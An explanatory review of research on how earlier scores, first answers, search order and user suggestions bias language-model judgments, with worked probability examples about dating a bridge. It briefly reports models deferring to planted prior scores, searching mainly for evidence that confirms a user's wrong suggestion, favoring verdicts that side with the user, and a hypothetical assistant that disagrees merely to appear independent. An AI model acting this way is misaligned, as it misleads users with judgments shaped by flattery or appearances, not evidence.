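Like the models, people let a secret affect what they say even when they don't name it. *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* describes an experiment by Wardlow Lane and colleagues in which a speaker hid one shape from a listener and then described another. The listener earned extra points for guessing the hidden shape, and the speaker had instructions to prevent this. A speaker who had hidden a large square often called the visible one "the small square", although the listener could see no other square.

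The human speakers in *Taking common ground into account* generally allowed for what the listener couldn't see, but not on every trial. People seem to find it harder to estimate what they would have thought without knowing a fact. Christian and Mazor cite research on hindsight bias in which people overestimated what they would have known, even when researchers warned them about the bias or paid them to overcome it. Mock jurors similarly struggle to disregard evidence when a judge tells them to.

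No one has given people and models the same tests, so it isn't clear which do better. Metaculus forecasters answered the questions that Li and colleagues used, but they did so before the outcomes were known, so they had nothing to ignore. Holtzman and West used no human writers and ran no formal test with human readers. A person keeping the word "violin" secret while writing a story might well put an orchestra in it.

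## Forming a view before consulting a source

Someone with an engineer's report that dates a bridge to 1934 may want a second opinion and ask a model for its view before the model reads the report. The comparison is useful only if the model's view is prior to the report, meaning that the model settled on it before the report could influence it.

A model might write "My own view is 1931" before it has searched. Because of the causal mask, a report it fetches later can't have influenced this closed-book answer.

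The model might present the same sentence as a "first impression" when the report is already in its context. The impression then comes before the final answer but after the report. It may still match what the model would have written without the report, but a reader can't tell from one reply.

Or the model might write afterwards that it had thought 1931 all along, though it may not have had an earlier view. A reader who sees only the reply can't tell which of these happened. To find out, the reader needs a log that shows whether the report or the answer entered the context first.

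A view formed before reading the report may still not be independent of it. If the report was online before training, the weights may already contain the date it gives. The report and the web pages in the training data may also all rely on one old newspaper article. In both cases, the closed-book answer partly repeats the same source, even though it came first.

Asking a model to reconstruct an earlier view is a poor substitute for recording it. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models 90 situations with two possible outcomes each and asked how likely each outcome was. In separate calls, Jhang told the models that one outcome had happened and asked them to set that aside and predict from the situation alone. People who know the outcome usually rate it as more likely than they would have without knowing it. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude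 Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated it, on average, slightly lower than in the forecasts they made without knowing the outcome. When Jhang left out the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's figures rose by 3.9 percentage points. The models may have been overcorrecting, but Jhang doesn't identify the cause.

### When agreement is extra evidence

In a 2001 paper on how laypeople should choose between experts, Alvin Goldman considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. A thousand followers who agree with the guru add nothing to the guru's own word, because they would agree whether the guru was right or wrong:

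P(follower agrees | guru asserts p, p is true) = P(follower agrees | guru asserts p, p is false)

A follower's agreement with a guru is extra evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. A student who checks the guru's proof, and would probably have noticed a mistake, therefore provides some support. A reader's agreement counts to the extent that the reader would have disagreed if the source had been wrong, even if the reader's view is partly based on the source.

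Suppose the bridge opened in either 1931 or 1934, and both years are equally likely at the start. The report is right 80% of the time, the model's closed-book answer is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The report gives 1934, which makes the odds 4 to 1 in favor of that year. If the closed-book answer is also 1934, the odds become 4 × (0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 9.3 to 1, a probability of 90%.

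Now suppose the model has the report in its context and copies the date half the time. It will say 1934 in 85% of cases if that is the right year and in 65% if it is not. Its agreement multiplies the odds by only 0.85 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.3. The table shows the probability that the bridge opened in 1934, given the dates from both the report and the model.

| How the model answers | Model says 1934 | Model says 1931 |
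|---|---|---|
| From its weights alone | 90% | 63% |
| Copies the report half the time | 84% | 63% |
| Always copies the report | 80% | Never happens |

Copying makes agreement less informative but leaves disagreement as informative as before, because a copied answer never disagrees with its source. So when a model reads a report and still contradicts it, the contradiction may deserve more attention than agreement would. The exception is a model like the invented Assistant C, which avoids the report's date to seem independent and so may disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the bridge.

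Philosophers have also asked what people should do when they disagree with someone who seems equally well placed to know. Adam Elga's answer depends on how likely they would have thought, before working through the question and hearing the other person's opinion, that they would be right if the two disagreed. David Christensen argues that people should judge the other person's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Otherwise they could treat any disagreement as evidence that the other person is unreliable. By this standard, a model that remembers 1931 shouldn't trust the report less merely because it gives 1934. It should consider who wrote the report and how they found the date. Thomas Kelly objects that the original evidence matters too, so someone who reasoned well from it is more justified in keeping their view than someone who reasoned badly.

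Some philosophers think a layperson's own view should carry no weight against an expert's. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief replaces the layperson's own reasons rather than adding to them. Jennifer Lackey replies that people who have set aside their own reasons can't notice when an authority says something outrageous. If Zagzebski is right, the model's 1931 shouldn't count against the engineer's 1934, but a record of the model's 1931 would still show what the report changed.

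### Graders who see an earlier score

Many companies have a language model grade a text, revise it and grade it again. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether leaving the first grade in the context affects the second. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers picked that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, without telling the models.

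Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores when given this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1.

The models' deference may be partly reasonable. A low score from an earlier grader is some evidence that a text is weak, and the models had no instructions to doubt it. But even reasonable deference makes the second score depend on the first, so a company that averages the two as if they were independent counts the first grader's opinion more than once.

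Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-4.1: an instruction to analyze the answer step by step against each criterion, and a warning that earlier scores and revision details "MUST NOT influence your judgment". They tested both on a single summary and on 219 marketing messages that people had already labeled for compliance with the rules. For each message, the prompt presented a wrong label as an earlier judgment.

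| Instruction | Summary: no earlier score | Summary: earlier score shown | Messages: no earlier label (% correct) | Messages: wrong label shown (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | 76.3 | 68.5 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | 68.0 | 62.6 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | 74.4 | 74.4 |

Step-by-step analysis increased the drop in the model's score on the summary from 0.43 to 0.63 points. On the messages, it lowered accuracy even without an earlier label. The warning removed the average loss of accuracy on the messages, but the warned model still changed 7 of the 163 labels it got right by itself to the wrong label it was shown. Its score on the summary still fell by 0.46 points.

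The warning did stop the summary's score from depending on whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Comparing only different earlier scores would therefore have made the warned grader look independent. The remaining influence was visible only when its scores were compared with those given without an earlier score.

Other attempts to remove the influence through reasoning have also had little success. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o high or low hints before numerical predictions, and found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the hint was enough to remove its effect. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), longer deliberation did not reduce such effects. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt reduced the effects slightly on all five test items, but five are too few to be sure the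 reduction is real.

### Search agents and the first page of results

An agent that searches for evidence forms views as it reads, so its view before opening a second document may depend on the first. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how much the starting point matters. They invented small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so the models couldn't answer from memory.

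One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents named Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and two named Maren Morrow. The first page of results always listed one document for each name and one irrelevant document, and the researchers changed only which name came first. The agent had three actions, and each search or opened document used one.

Putting the wrong name first made nine of the ten models give it more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The effect on the tenth, Claude Fable 5, is unclear because too many of its responses were missing. When the prompt instead supplied all five relevant documents in full, which document came first made a clear difference only for Qwen3-Next, at 7.5 points.

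The two arrangements differ in more than timing, because a searching agent sees short previews, has to choose what to open and may run out of actions. Order seems to affect some models' answers by changing what they read. When the wrong name came first, Claude Opus 5 did not open the document with the right name in 142 of 200 trials, and it gave the wrong name in 43% of those 142. In the other 58 trials, it opened that document and never gave the wrong name. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the document with the right name, but still gave the wrong name in 66% of the trials in which it did.

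Xiao and Yu also had the user suggest a wrong answer and ask the agent to check it. This lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 points in six of nine models, and had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Luna included the wrong name in 79% of its searches when the user suggested it, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing, so it mostly found documents that supported the suggestion.

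Asking the model to state its own hypothesis before searching did much less harm. Changes in accuracy ranged from −6.0 to +9.5 points, and the only clear change was an improvement in GLM-5. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants a model to answer first, but the events were fictional, so the models had no prior information about them and no firm view to defend.

### Answering first and retrieving afterwards

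Some retrieval systems include a closed-book step. In *Astute RAG* (2024), the model first sees only the question and writes passages from its own knowledge. The software combines these with retrieved passages and labels each one as internal or external. The model then groups passages that agree, identifies conflicts and removes unreliable material, sometimes in several rounds. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), the model finally proposes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable, based partly on how often a claim appears and whether different sources confirm it.

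In the first step, the model writes the internal passages before it sees the retrieved ones, but the last step can still count the same evidence twice. Three passages that a model writes from memory are not three independent sources. If the model learned the date from a web page that the search then retrieves, the internal and external passages aren't independent either. The labels show whether each passage came from memory or retrieval, but not where its information originally came from.

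*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) describes a system that uses the closed-book answer to decide whether to search at all. It should search only if

P(search finds the right text) × P(model answers correctly from it) > P(closed-book answer is correct)

If a search finds the right text 80% of the time and the model uses it correctly 90% of the time, searching gives the right answer 72% of the time. A closed-book answer with a 75% chance of being right is then the better choice. The formula assumes that a model can't answer correctly from the wrong documents, although Lewis and colleagues' early system sometimes did. A system that follows the rule also loses the chance to check its closed-book answer against a source when it decides not to search.

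Answering a question before reading a false document can protect a model from being misled by it. This happened in Jeripity Venkata's experiments, most clearly for DeepSeek V3. The same resistance would be harmful if the model's first answer were wrong and the document were right.

### Mistaken first answers

Models are often wrong when they answer from memory. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), models answered between 73.0% and 92.8% of questions correctly this way on one set and between 39.4% and 61.2% on another. A model with no relevant knowledge may also invent an answer, which then looks like a view it already held.

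An unreliable answer can still be a useful check. Suppose a model dates bridges correctly 40% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over 20 other years. If the report's date is wrong, the model has a 3% chance of giving the same wrong date. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the report is right by about 13, far more than in the example with two possible years. In practice, mistakes aren't spread evenly, and a popular wrong date may appear in both the training data and the report, so agreement is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

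A model's confidence is also an imperfect guide to which answer to keep. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted misleading numbers when the models were confidently wrong, but gave in when they were right and unsure. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) reports a similar problem in multilingual models, where a wrong belief brought out by the language of the question could suppress correct evidence written in another language.

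### When the first answer stays in the context

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's final answer changes when its first answer is visible. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, and asked it to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The researchers either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".

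Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. In another test, the researchers replaced a correct first answer with an obviously wrong one, and the model usually changed the wrong answer, so it wasn't just copying what it saw.

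Hiding the first answer didn't make the model weigh advice well. If a model is 80% confident in answer B and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks A, Bayes' rule gives

P(B is correct | advice is A) = (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under this rule, leaving it 30 points too low on average. When the answer was visible, confidence ended up 9 points too high. Seeing the answer seems to have offset part of the overreaction. The rule assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's own, but the prompt described an adviser trained on exactly the same data, so the ideal response is less clear.

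A first answer can also affect answers to other questions. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested 22 open models with pairs of questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong supplied a yes or no to the first question as if the model had given it, and changing that word shifted the model's answer to the second. Some of this shift is reasonable, because the main prompt asked the model to answer as one person taking a survey, and people's opinions tend to fit together. Removing a single direction from the models' internal states, which requires access to those internals, eliminated at least 83% of the effect. Armstrong did not test whether a first answer changes how a model reads a document.

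### Separate calls, withheld documents and records

A user or developer can keep the first answer and the reading of the report apart in several ways.

| Arrangement | Can the report's text affect the first answer? | Can the first answer affect the second? |
|---|---|---|
| Report already in the context, model asked for a first impression | Yes | Yes |
| Report withheld until after the first answer | No | Yes |
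| Separate calls, one without the report and one with it | No | No |
| First answer recorded outside the context before the report arrives | No | Only if the software shows it to the model |

Withholding the report is enough if the user only needs the model's view before reading it. Separate calls are better for comparing two answers, because neither answer can influence the other. But both calls use the same weights, so a mistake learned in training can appear in both. Several estimates in one reply aren't independent either. Jhang points out that the model can use the earlier estimates when it writes the later ones.

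The wording of the closed-book question can also reveal what the source says. In one of Christian and Mazor's experiments, models could send a question to a fresh copy of themselves that hadn't seen a person's race or gender. When told to ignore these details, Qwen left gendered pronouns in 78% of the questions it sent. A model that has read the engineer's report might similarly ask its copy whether the bridge "really" opened in 1931. The user can avoid this by writing the question before the model sees the report.

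Someone or something then has to reconcile the two answers. A program can easily check whether two dates match, but a model that compares the answers sees both and may favor one for the wrong reasons. Christian and Mazor showed GPT-4.1 the verdict of a copy of itself that didn't know which person in a dispute was the user. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% of the time when it didn't.

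Records of first answers also allow tests of the whole system that would be impossible with final answers alone. *IRB* (2026) sorts questions by whether the closed-book answer was right and whether the search found the right documents. When a question contained a false assumption that the model could recognize from memory, relevant documents sometimes led it to try to answer anyway. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) measures the share of correct closed-book answers that become wrong after retrieval.

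*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) proposes running each question with and without an earlier wrong answer in the context, while keeping the documents, tools and settings the same. It recommends logging the searches, the exact passages that entered the context and the final answer. In the bridge example, also logging the time of each step would show whether the model wrote "1931" before it received the report.
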